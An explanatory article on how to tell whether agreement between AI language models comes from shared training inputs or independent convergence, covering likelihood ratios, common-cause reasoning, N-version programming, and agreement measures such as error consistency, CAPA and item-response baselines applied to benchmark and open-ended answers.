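# How to tell whether AI models agree because they share training data or because they converged independently

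## What could make two models agree

More than twenty laboratories now release large language models, and models from different laboratories often give the same answers, make the same mistakes and express similar values. Someone who gets the same answer from three assistants may treat it as three separate confirmations. A developer who finds its own model's errors in a competitor's product may suspect copying, while some researchers see evidence that capable models are converging on the same picture of the world. These conclusions all depend on why the models agree, which the agreement alone doesn't show.

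*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to pick any word, and 372 of the 816 answers (46%) were "serendipity". The next most common answer, "apple", appeared 44 times. "Serendipity" is rare in ordinary text, ranking 113th by frequency among the 122 different words the models gave. Since it is also no more correct than any other word, the agreement has to come from something the models have in common.

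Two or more models agree when they give the same answer, make the same error, or organise inputs in the same way internally. A shared input is anything used to train all of them: weights, documents, another model's outputs, or human ratings and instructions.

### How a language model is made

A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in a fixed design, called an architecture. Almost every current language model uses some version of the transformer architecture. Developers start with random weights and feed in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web. At each step, they adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that came next in the text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

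Developers then continue training the model on example instructions paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write some of these examples, and other models write many of the rest. Preference training follows. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model trains on answers that people or other models have ranked. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. For mathematics and code, the score can come from an automatic check.

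Some open projects publish a copy of the model after every training stage, so researchers can see which stage introduced an answer. Parikh did this with OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 tries. After SFT it was the most common answer, with 27 of 198, and its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL. The word occurs in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, and in one part of that data an imaginary tool that returns random words returns "serendipity" most often. This suggests that the SFT examples contributed to the answer, but it is only a correlation. Showing that they matter would require retraining the model without them.

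The jump at SFT is also partly an artefact, because a base model must learn to answer questions before its answers can be compared. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that SFT mostly brings out preferences already formed in pretraining. They fine-tuned the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics to be tested. When asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt and language, the model produced one dominant image for each, although none of those images had appeared in the fine-tuning data. The researchers then added a single odd metaphor for each topic, such as one comparing time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt it and still called time a river in 48% of its answers. The odd metaphor took hold only when the data included five to seven copies of it.

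The test was narrow, covering only five topics and one small base model. If the result holds more widely, two developers could write entirely separate sets of SFT examples and still end up with models that agree, because the preference existed before training on either set.

### The possible causes

Seven things can produce agreement between two models, and they enter at different points.

| Cause | Where it enters | What would remove it |
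|---|---|---|
| Chance and the way of measuring | In the comparison, after training | A proper baseline and a stricter measure |
| Shared weights | At the start, when one model continues from another's weights | Training again from random weights |
| A shared teacher model | Mostly in SFT; also in pretraining, through web text that models wrote | Replacing the teacher's outputs |
| Shared documents | Mostly in pretraining | Training on text that does not overlap |
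| Shared human ratings and instructions | In SFT and preference training | New raters with new guidelines |
| Shared architecture and training objective | At every stage | A different design or a different objective |
| The facts of the world | Through all the data | Nothing, short of data about another world |

Chance produces more agreement than most people expect. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% of them even if their errors are independent. The form of the question also affects agreement. When Parikh asked for a painter in one word, the models gave Picasso 59% of the time, but without the length limit their replies led with Vincent van Gogh.

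Shared weights are common and often public knowledge. The Tülu 3 models start from Llama 3.1, whereas the developers of OLMo 3 pretrained their models from scratch. Agreement between Tülu and Llama may therefore amount to one result counted twice. Models can also be linked by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Sharing a teacher does not leave the same kind of link in the weights. Developers sometimes distill between their own models, as DeepSeek did when it trained its chat model v3-0324 on outputs from its reasoning model. Distillation can also happen by accident, because the web now contains a lot of model-written text.

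It is harder to say how much the training documents contribute. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers in many languages and finds that models' answers are more alike than people's in every language except Basque. It concludes that neither English-centred pretraining data nor reinforcement learning can be the whole cause. This inference is weaker than it looks, because changing the language of a question doesn't change the model's training, and a model may use what it learned from English when it answers in Swahili.

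Human ratings might also lead two models to agree. Rival developers might hire the same contractors, or write near-identical guidelines about sounding helpful and polite, and either would push their models in the same direction. This is plausible, but it needs its own evidence before it can be used as an explanation.

Models can also agree because they learn the same facts. Emily Wenger, a Duke University researcher who studies similarity between models, told AlgorithmWatch for *Are all LLMs the same?* that we expect models to be alike in their proper use of language and their adherence to facts. Models of materials are a clearer case than language models. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven separately developed models that predict how atoms interact. Despite differences in design and data, they arrange atomic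 environments internally in much the same way, and these arrangements reflect trends from the periodic table. Chemistry is the obvious explanation, though different datasets can still overlap.

### What genuine convergence means

Shared training data and independent convergence can both explain the same agreement, so we can say whether the agreement depends on shared data only after specifying which data. For example, two models both answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and both learned it from documents. Removing one encyclopedia article from both training sets would not change their agreement, because thousands of other pages state the same fact, but removing every text that mentions France would end it.

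Genuine convergence is therefore agreement that would remain if a particular shared input were removed or replaced, so it is always relative to that input. The Paris answer is genuine convergence relative to the encyclopedia article, but not relative to all text about France. If two assistants built on Llama 3.1 still agree after one developer swaps in new SFT data, their agreement is genuine relative to the SFT data, but the test doesn't show whether it comes from the shared weights. If replacing an input cuts agreement from 60% to 45%, that input accounts for some of the agreement and something else accounts for the rest.

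Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) ranks the evidence in a way that fits this definition. Strong models trained on the same data may resemble each other because they are better at picking up that dataset's quirks. Resemblance between models trained on different datasets is stronger evidence, and resemblance between a language model and a vision model is stronger still. Phillip Isola of MIT, who thinks such models are converging, says this is because "they're both shadows of the same world".

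Moving up that ranking removes more of the shared data but not the shared architecture and objective, which are a third possible cause of agreement. Two developers could train on texts with no sentence in common and still get matching models because both used a transformer, trained it to predict the next word, and then rewarded it for answers that raters liked. This agreement would not come from shared documents, but it would still be no evidence that the models are right.

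The training objective can raise agreement without supplying any content of its own. Suppose two models each compare time to a river in 40% of their answers. If their answers are independent, both will make the comparison 16% of the time. If further training concentrates each model on its most common answer, so that each compares time to a river in 90% of its answers, both will do so 81% of the time, although nothing new has passed between them. Parikh cites work by GX-Chen and colleagues showing that, under common reinforcement learning settings, the target distribution of answers does have a single peak.

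Fortier and colleagues suggest that the training objective itself may push models towards the same answer. They prompted three base models from different developers, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, with an opening in the style of an assistant. None had been through supervised fine-tuning. All three favoured "shadow" for doubt and "bridge" for language. For time, Llama favoured "river" while the other two favoured "thief". But the researchers did not examine the pretraining data, and both "beyond a shadow of a doubt" and "time is a thief" are familiar English phrases. Shared documents could explain all of these results, so the role of the objective remains a conjecture.

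### When agreement is evidence for one cause over another

Agreement favours one cause over another only if it is more probable under that cause. Philosophers call this the law of likelihood. An observation O favours hypothesis H₁ over H₂ when P(O | H₁) is greater than P(O | H₂). The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly O favours H₁.

In an invented example, model A has answered a question, and model B either trained on A's outputs (copying) or had no contact with A or A's sources (independence). If A's answer is correct and B's makers trained it well, B will give the same answer with probability 0.95 on either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the match can't help distinguish copying from independence, and neither can a thousand more like it. If A's answer is instead an odd mistake, such as a date that is wrong by eleven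 years, B repeats it with probability 0.30 if it copied and 0.01 if it did not, which gives a ratio of 30 in favor of copying.

A ratio of 30 multiplies the prior odds of copying by 30, so it does not by itself imply a 97% chance of copying. Someone who put the odds at 1 to 10 beforehand should now put them at 3 to 1, while someone who started at 1 to 300 should only reach 1 to 10. The ratio also compares only copying and independence, leaving out other explanations. If the wrong date appears on a popular website that both developers collected, B might repeat it with probability 0.25 without having seen A's outputs. The error is then only 1.2 times as likely under copying as under shared documents, which is almost no evidence for one over the other, though independence still explains the error poorly.

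Biologists have worked out the general form of this argument. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, ask how strongly a trait found in two species favours a common ancestor over separate ones. In a simple model where a trait has long-run probability p, changes at rate r, and the two species split t units of time ago, the likelihood ratio is

1 + ((1 − p) / p) × e^(−2rt).

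Just after the split, the last factor is 1 and the ratio is 1/p, so a trait with a probability of 0.01 gives a ratio of 100. Over time, the factor shrinks and the ratio falls towards 1. The invented numbers above fit this formula with the last factor at 0.29, which gives a ratio of about 30 when p is 0.01 and 1.02 when p is 0.95. Fine-tuning is not genetic drift, so the formula should not be used to calculate exact values for language models. But rare shared traits are probably still much stronger evidence than common ones, and later training probably still weakens that evidence gradually.

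Agreement on good answers can also be evidence of shared training data. Darwin thought adaptive similarities "almost valueless" as evidence of descent, since whales and fish both need a streamlined body to swim. Sober and Steel offer the genetic code as a counterexample. It does the same useful job in every living thing, yet biologists regard its near-universality as strong evidence of common ancestry. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the trait would be without a shared ancestor. Similarly, "serendipity" is a good answer to Parikh's question, but agreement on it is still informative because so many other answers were equally good.

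How informative an agreement is depends on the baseline, the amount of agreement to expect if the explanation under test were false. Assistants trained separately to sound thoughtful and pleasant might well favour a word like "serendipity" without any contact, so a baseline that treats every word in the English dictionary as equally likely would produce an enormous but misleading likelihood ratio in favour of copying.

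### The same problem in philosophy, biology and software

Hans Reichenbach argued in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death, that if two events occur together more often than chance allows and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once that cause is taken into account. He called this screening off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a theatre troupe whose two leading actors eat together. Suppose the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Both are then ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were unrelated. On a night when both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 88%. A long record can therefore show that a common cause exists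 even though the actors may have fallen ill by coincidence on any one night, and a single matching answer from two models may likewise be a coincidence.

Two complications in that literature also arise with language models. First, when a correlation has two common causes, controlling for one still leaves a correlation. If two models shared a teacher as well as training documents, an experimenter who replaces the shared documents will still find some agreement, and may wrongly attribute it to the facts. Second, some correlations have no common cause. In *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001), Elliott Sober gives the example of two quantities that have both risen for centuries and so correlate without any connection. Benchmark scores from two laboratories that both improve every year will correlate for the same reason.

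Biologists distinguish similarity due to shared descent from similarity due to independent adaptation. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) imagined a researcher comparing brain and body size in eight species. If the eight are really four pairs of close relatives, the researcher has closer to four data points than eight. In his extreme case, two ancestral species each give rise to 100 almost identical descendants, and a sample of fifty from those 200 species is effectively a sample of two. A panel of 105 language models that includes sixteen versions of GPT has the same defect. The natural correction is to estimate an effective number of models, which is the number of fully independent models that would provide as much evidence as the panel.

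Software engineers have tried to make programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a vote among their outputs, on the assumption that the versions will rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence problem and were told not to discuss it with each other. Six programs never failed in a million tests, and the rest succeeded on more than 99%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply roughly 127 such tests.

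Programmers at both universities made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson thought such faults might come from the hard parts of the problem or from common misconceptions. They had not restricted the use of reference books, so some faults may have come from a shared source. Proponents of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. The question has become practical again because language models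 have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports.

The 27 programs suggest that 0.01, the chance in the invented example that an independent model would make one particular odd mistake, may be too low for some questions. On a question that tends to produce the same mistake in independent models, the chance might be 0.15, which would lower the likelihood ratio in favour of copying from 30 to 2.

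## Measuring agreement on questions with a right answer

A benchmark is a set of test questions with known answers, so researchers can use it to separate agreement on correct answers from agreement on mistakes. Raw agreement rates would make better models look more alike, even if their errors were independent, because accurate models agree mostly by both being right.

### Correcting for accuracy

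The simplest correction is to keep only the questions that both models get wrong, and count how often they choose the same wrong option:

error agreement = (questions with the same wrong answer) / (questions both models get wrong).

On a question with k options, two models that guessed evenly among the wrong ones would choose the same answer 1/(k − 1) of the time, or one time in three with four options. Error agreement excludes every question that at least one model gets right, so a pair of models with ten shared errors can score the same as a pair with a thousand. It is also useless for true-or-false questions, which have only one wrong answer.

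Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann devised error consistency in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. It uses all the questions but records only whether each answer was right or wrong. If two independent models have accuracies a₁ and a₂, they will be both right or both wrong on a share of questions equal to

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

If the share actually observed is c_obs, then

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

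The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that succeed and fail on exactly the same questions. But Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that a pair can score 1 even if the models give different wrong answers every time they fail.

Their alternative is chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It keeps the formula for error consistency but counts only matching answers as agreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Observed agreement becomes

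c_obs = the average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o),

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the two models' probabilities for option o, and the sum runs over all the options. The chance level becomes

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × the average of 1/(k − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The last factor assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

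With probabilities, CAPA can distinguish a near-tie from a firm choice. Two models that split 49–51 and 51–49 between two options have different top answers but almost identical outputs. But two identical models score below 1 whenever they divide probability between options. A model that puts 0.8 on one option and 0.2 on another matches a copy of itself with probability 0.68. If a developer doesn't release probabilities, researchers can give the chosen answer a probability of 1.

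Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and give one definite answer to each question. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions and would share a wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.013, so chance agreement is 0.653. If they actually agree on 0.76, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. This means their agreement is about 31% of the way from chance to complete agreement.

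Very different pairs can reach that same 0.76. Here are two invented ones, both made up of models with 80% accuracy.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70% | 74% |
| Exactly one right | 20% | 12% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 6% | 2% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4% | 12% |
| Error agreement | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Error consistency | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| CAPA | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The models in pair A tend to give the same wrong answers. In pair B, wrong answers match less often than random guesses would, and the CAPA score comes from the models succeeding on the same questions, perhaps only because some questions are easier. Pair A is much more suspicious to someone looking for copying, yet both pairs have the same CAPA score and pair B has higher error consistency. Reporting error agreement alongside either measure is safer.

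### What the large comparisons found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured error agreement on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. Average error agreement was 0.42 on Hugging Face, compared with 0.127 if models chose randomly among the wrong options, and 0.60 on HELM, compared with 0.33. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

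The researchers then used regression to find which features of a pair of models were associated with higher error agreement. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 0.066 and having the same base architecture added 0.076. On HELM, where architecture was often unknown, a shared company added only 0.022. Accuracy mattered more there. The regression predicts an error agreement of 0.60 for an average pair from different companies, and about 0.74 when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The measured features explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM.

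None of these coefficients isolates a cause. Models with the same architecture on a public leaderboard are often fine-tuned versions of the same released weights, so the architecture coefficient probably reflects some effect of shared weights. Models from the same company may share training documents, a teacher model or raters.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well a résumé matched a job description in 1,800 pairings. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences, which gave about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. This number is less striking than it looks, because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings. If the two models' ratings and the human's were all unrelated and varied equally, the correlation would still be 0.5.

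Goel and colleagues used CAPA and found the same link with accuracy. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared only models from different developers, to limit the effect of shared weights and distillation. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores on both benchmarks, and the trend held in all 14 subjects of one of them, MMLU-Pro.

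Part of this trend could come from the questions. Suppose that on 10% of a benchmark's questions, one wrong option is so tempting that every model chooses it. On the other 90%, models err independently and spread their errors evenly over three wrong options. Two weak models that each miss half of these ordinary questions will have an error agreement of 0.54 and a CAPA of 0.14. For two strong models that each miss a tenth of them, the figures are 0.94 and 0.49. The strong models agree more only because they miss fewer ordinary questions, which leaves the tempting ones as almost all of the questions that both models miss.

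As a preliminary check on difficulty, Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly. They found that similarity was about the same at every level, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. In the imaginary benchmark, all the excess agreement would come from the hardest tenth, so traps that extreme can't be the whole explanation. But the check still relied on CAPA's assumption that errors are evenly spread, and mildly tempting wrong answers at every level of difficulty could also produce the trend.

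They also found a steeper trend among instruction-tuned models than among base models. They suggest this may be because developers fine-tuned on similar instruction data, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

Their check on architecture is harder to interpret. They compared two 7B models from the same developer, a Falcon3 transformer and a Falcon3 model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. The instruction-tuned versions had a CAPA of 0.11, and the researchers concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. However, the Falcon transformer scored 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.16 with a Mistral model, both transformers from other companies, while the Mamba version scored 0.07 and 0.06 with the same two models. One would expect this pattern if architecture did matter, but also if the two Falcon models had different training data, and the comparison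 can't separate these explanations.

### Newer models

Correlated errors have persisted in 2026 models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. This is an ordinary correlation based on whether each model answered each question correctly, so, like error consistency, it ignores which wrong answer each model gave.

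A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, helps to interpret such figures. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of questions on which both are wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂)).

For two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, independence gives 4%. A correlation of 0.4 raises this to 10.4%.

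Whether two models come from the same family makes a fairly small difference to how much they agree. On the easier benchmarks, Chen found a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On MMLU-Pro, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Gorbett and colleagues found a wider gap, 0.36 against 0.26, when they used simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. But both models in a pair accepted the same false claim about as often across families (8.9%) as within them (9.8%), because differences in accuracy also affect how often both are wrong.

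Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. When Chen widened the test to 67 models, all of them missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The uncertainty is wide with only 17 problems, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports the same pattern among nine models used as judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Half of the confusions on those items came from a shared tendency to call something a contradiction when it wasn't.

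*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question on a Colombian law benchmark chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Figures like this need care when compared with error agreement between pairs of models, because the two measures can differ. If three of four failing models choose the same option, 75% of the models chose it, but only three of the six possible pairs, or 50%, match.

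### Some wrong answers attract everyone

Random guessing is too weak a baseline for most of these results. Question writers try to make wrong options tempting, and two students who have never met will often fall for the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, replace it with a baseline measured separately for each question. To judge one pair of models, they set that pair aside and look at the wrong answers from all the others. If those models gave N wrong answers to a question, and n of them fell on a particular option, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random match is

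h = Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where the sum runs over the wrong options. Suppose the other models gave 20 wrong answers to a four-option question, with 14 on one option, four on another and two on the last. Then h is 196/380, or 0.52, compared with 0.33 under even guessing.

Their score starts from the questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong, and asks how often both give the same wrong answer. For independent models with error rates e₁ and e₂, the expected rate is

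e₁e₂ / (e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂) × (the average of h).

The corrected score rescales the difference between the observed and expected rates, as CAPA does. In pair A from the table, 30 of every 100 questions are missed by at least one model, and the two models give the same wrong answer on six of those 30, a rate of 0.20. If h averages 0.52, the expected rate is 0.057 and the corrected score is 0.15. Pair B has a rate of 2 in 26 and a corrected score of 0.02, so this measure separates two pairs that CAPA could not.

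Tieman and Markou applied it to 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, different models gave the same wrong answer up to 3.2 times as often as they would if each wrong option were equally likely. CAPA therefore gave higher scores than the stricter measure, although the two ranked the pairs of models in nearly the same order. CAPA is good enough for finding which models are most alike, but a score above zero is weak evidence that anything besides the questions makes them alike. Some excess agreement remained under the stricter measure. The average score was 0.17 for the 20% of pairs with the most similar writing, as measured by file compression, and 0.09 for the 20% with the least similar.

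This baseline still leaves out part of the problem. It allows for tempting options, but it assumes that a model is equally likely to fail on every question, so agreement that comes from some questions being harder remains in the score. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tried to remove that as well. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and the new analysis used the same two leaderboards. It applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. The probability that model j handles answer option i correctly, by choosing it if it is right and avoiding it if it is wrong, is

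Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the option is to handle, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability.

When dᵢ was fixed at the same value for every option, models appeared strongly correlated, much as in the earlier studies. Letting dᵢ vary across options removed much of the excess correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

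A low correlation under this method does not show that the models are independent, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model had picked up the same false claim from the same website, the question would look hard. When Jo and colleagues fitted their method to OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no correlation among them, even though these models probably share data and design. The correlation emerged only as the researchers added models from other companies, whose different answers showed that some of the questions were not hard for everyone. Tieman and Markou's item-by-item baseline has the same weakness, since a source that reached all 38 models would raise h and its effect would not appear in the score.

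Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so how well a baseline fits the data can't settle which one to use. An analyst has to decide beforehand which sources of agreement to treat as ordinary, then check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. They did find signs of real dependence among the Hugging Face models. When they allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters that matched developers and model families better than they matched subjects such as mathematics. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or just too similar for the method to work.

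### Agreement created by the test

The way a researcher runs a test can also make models appear to fail together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, which other researchers might read as a shared gap in knowledge. Ali computed the correlations between questions and then the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, each of which measures how much of the variation follows a single pattern.

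Ali began with repeated answers from one model. A model's knowledge doesn't change between runs through the benchmark, so it can't make two questions right together in some runs and wrong together in others. In 12 experiments with a separate random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) for each answer, no groups of questions varied together in this way. Groups did appear when all the questions in a run shared one seed, because a random draw that favoured "B" at a certain step favoured it for every question answered at that step. Giving all the questions in a run the same worked examples had a similar effect. One model, Llama-3-8B, copied the answer letters from the examples.

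Ali then gave 500 questions to 24 models four times, moving the options along by one letter each time. If a group of questions reflects missing knowledge, the same questions should stay together after the move. If it reflects a preference for certain letters, the group should instead follow the letter of the correct answer. The largest pattern after overall skill followed the letter, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.64, compared with −0.06 to 0.16 for the question itself.

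Much of this came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time and so looked skilled on questions whose correct answer was "A". Without it, differences in skill could explain the size of the largest pattern, though a weaker excess remained elsewhere.

Counting a question as correct only if a model gets it right in all four positions removes most of this effect, because a model that guesses by letter will succeed at most once in 256 tries. The remaining effect was barely statistically significant. It disappeared when Ali removed one model from each of two pairs of successive releases (Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B). It also disappeared when Ali removed only Llama-3.2-1B, so its source is uncertain. Ali did not test why the models in each pair fail together.

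Larger models can also have letter preferences. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that when researchers shuffled the options on a graduate-level science test, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content in only 56% of cases. It also found that a minority of the questions seemed ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Two models that both give the right answer to a mislabelled question will appear to share an error, and this affects accurate models most because they have few other errors.

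Grading software can also make models seem to share errors. Chen at first used a program that took the first letter it found in a reply as the answer. It misread replies from models that wrote at length, and changed the measured accuracy of Llama-4-Maverick by 26 percentage points. Any two such models would have seemed to fail on many of the same questions.

### Why a high score does not identify the cause

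Two models may still share far more wrong answers than expected after a researcher has rotated the options, checked the answer key and used the stricter baseline. Several causes could produce the same score. One model may have been built from the other's weights, or both may have learned from the same teacher model or the same documents. They may also share a weakness, such as poor arithmetic, that leads them to the same wrong options without any contact, which is how Knight and Leveson's programmers made matching mistakes.

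A baseline estimated from other models already includes the effect of anything they all share, such as a popular encyclopedia in their training data. If a pair of models agrees more than this baseline predicts, the two probably have something in common that most of the others lack. In the data of Kim and colleagues, one pair of models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The difficulty of the questions is a poor explanation for this, because the other models faced the same questions, but we can't tell from the figure alone whether the two models share weights or were trained on the outputs of the same teacher model.

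## Measuring agreement on open-ended questions

Many requests to assistants, such as for a slogan or a metaphor, have no right answer. If two models give the same response to one of these, it can't be because both are correct. But open-ended answers are rarely identical, so researchers must decide which ones count as the same.

### Deciding whether two answers match

The most common method uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then compare two lists u and v by their cosine similarity,

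cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. This works on answers of any length, but the score also reflects style and layout. In a pilot with free-form answers, Parikh found that Ernie 4.5 looked like the most unusual model on the list, mainly because it was wordy and formatted its replies differently. When it had to answer in one word, it was more conventional than most. Broken text can also look like originality. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, only eight of 253 pairs of models were less alike than people were, and all eight included a very small model whose writing became incoherent in some languages.

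Alternatively, a language model can read each answer and label its main idea. Labels ignore style, but measured agreement depends on how broad the labels are. Agreement on metaphors for time will rise if the labeller counts "time is a tide" as a river metaphor, and fall if it separates slow rivers from fast ones. The labeller may also have the same habits as the models whose answers it reads.

The third method is to ask for a single word and count exact matches. This needs no other model and anyone can check the count, but it doesn't measure tone or argument. The length limit can also change the answer, as when the models Parikh tested switched from Van Gogh to Picasso. The limit made little difference in categories with a clear favourite. For trees, "oak" made up 94% of answers with the limit and 95% without it. Rankings of individual models were less stable, with a correlation of 0.58 between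 the two versions.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with GPT-4 and chose 100 for testing. They sampled 50 answers to each query from each of more than 70 models, using settings that allow the answers to vary, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. They compared the answers using an OpenAI embedding model.

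The average cosine similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. These values are also written as 71% to 82%, but they are not the percentage of answers that matched. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, but this is weak evidence of agreement between separate developers because Alibaba made both.

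The researchers also took the 50 most similar answers to each query and counted how many models had produced them. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about eight models.

Jiang and colleagues write that the causes "remain unclear due to proprietary training details". They suggest that developers may share data pipelines, or that model-written text may have contaminated the training data, but they didn't test either idea.

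### How similar are two different ideas?

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues compared answers to unrelated queries and found similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this baseline is far too low. Two writers answering the same question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ.

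They obtained 43 models' original answers from Jiang and colleagues and looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt that used different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". For 50 prompts, they used clusters in the embeddings to decide which ideas were different. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer from the text alone. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second.

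| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, from Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, according to labels | 54% | 20% |

Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas therefore pass the 0.8 threshold that the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs still pass it 1.9 to 3.1 times as often, so an effect remains. But the 61% in the first row comes from pairs of answers by the same model, while Schaeffer and colleagues drew their different-idea pairs from the pooled answers of many models. Some of the remaining effect therefore comes from individual models repeating themselves, not from different models agreeing.

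The figures for different models are harder to interpret. An average similarity of 0.71, the bottom of the original range, is about what two answers with different ideas would score. An average of 0.82 is well above that, so the most similar models probably share ideas more often. This comparison is rough because the two analyses used different sets of prompts and models. Cosine similarity is also a weak guide to shared ideas. It scores a pair of answers with the same idea higher than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

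The stricter baseline might be too strict because, like the multiple-choice baselines estimated from other models' errors, it includes any agreement that comes from something all the models share, such as a writing style.

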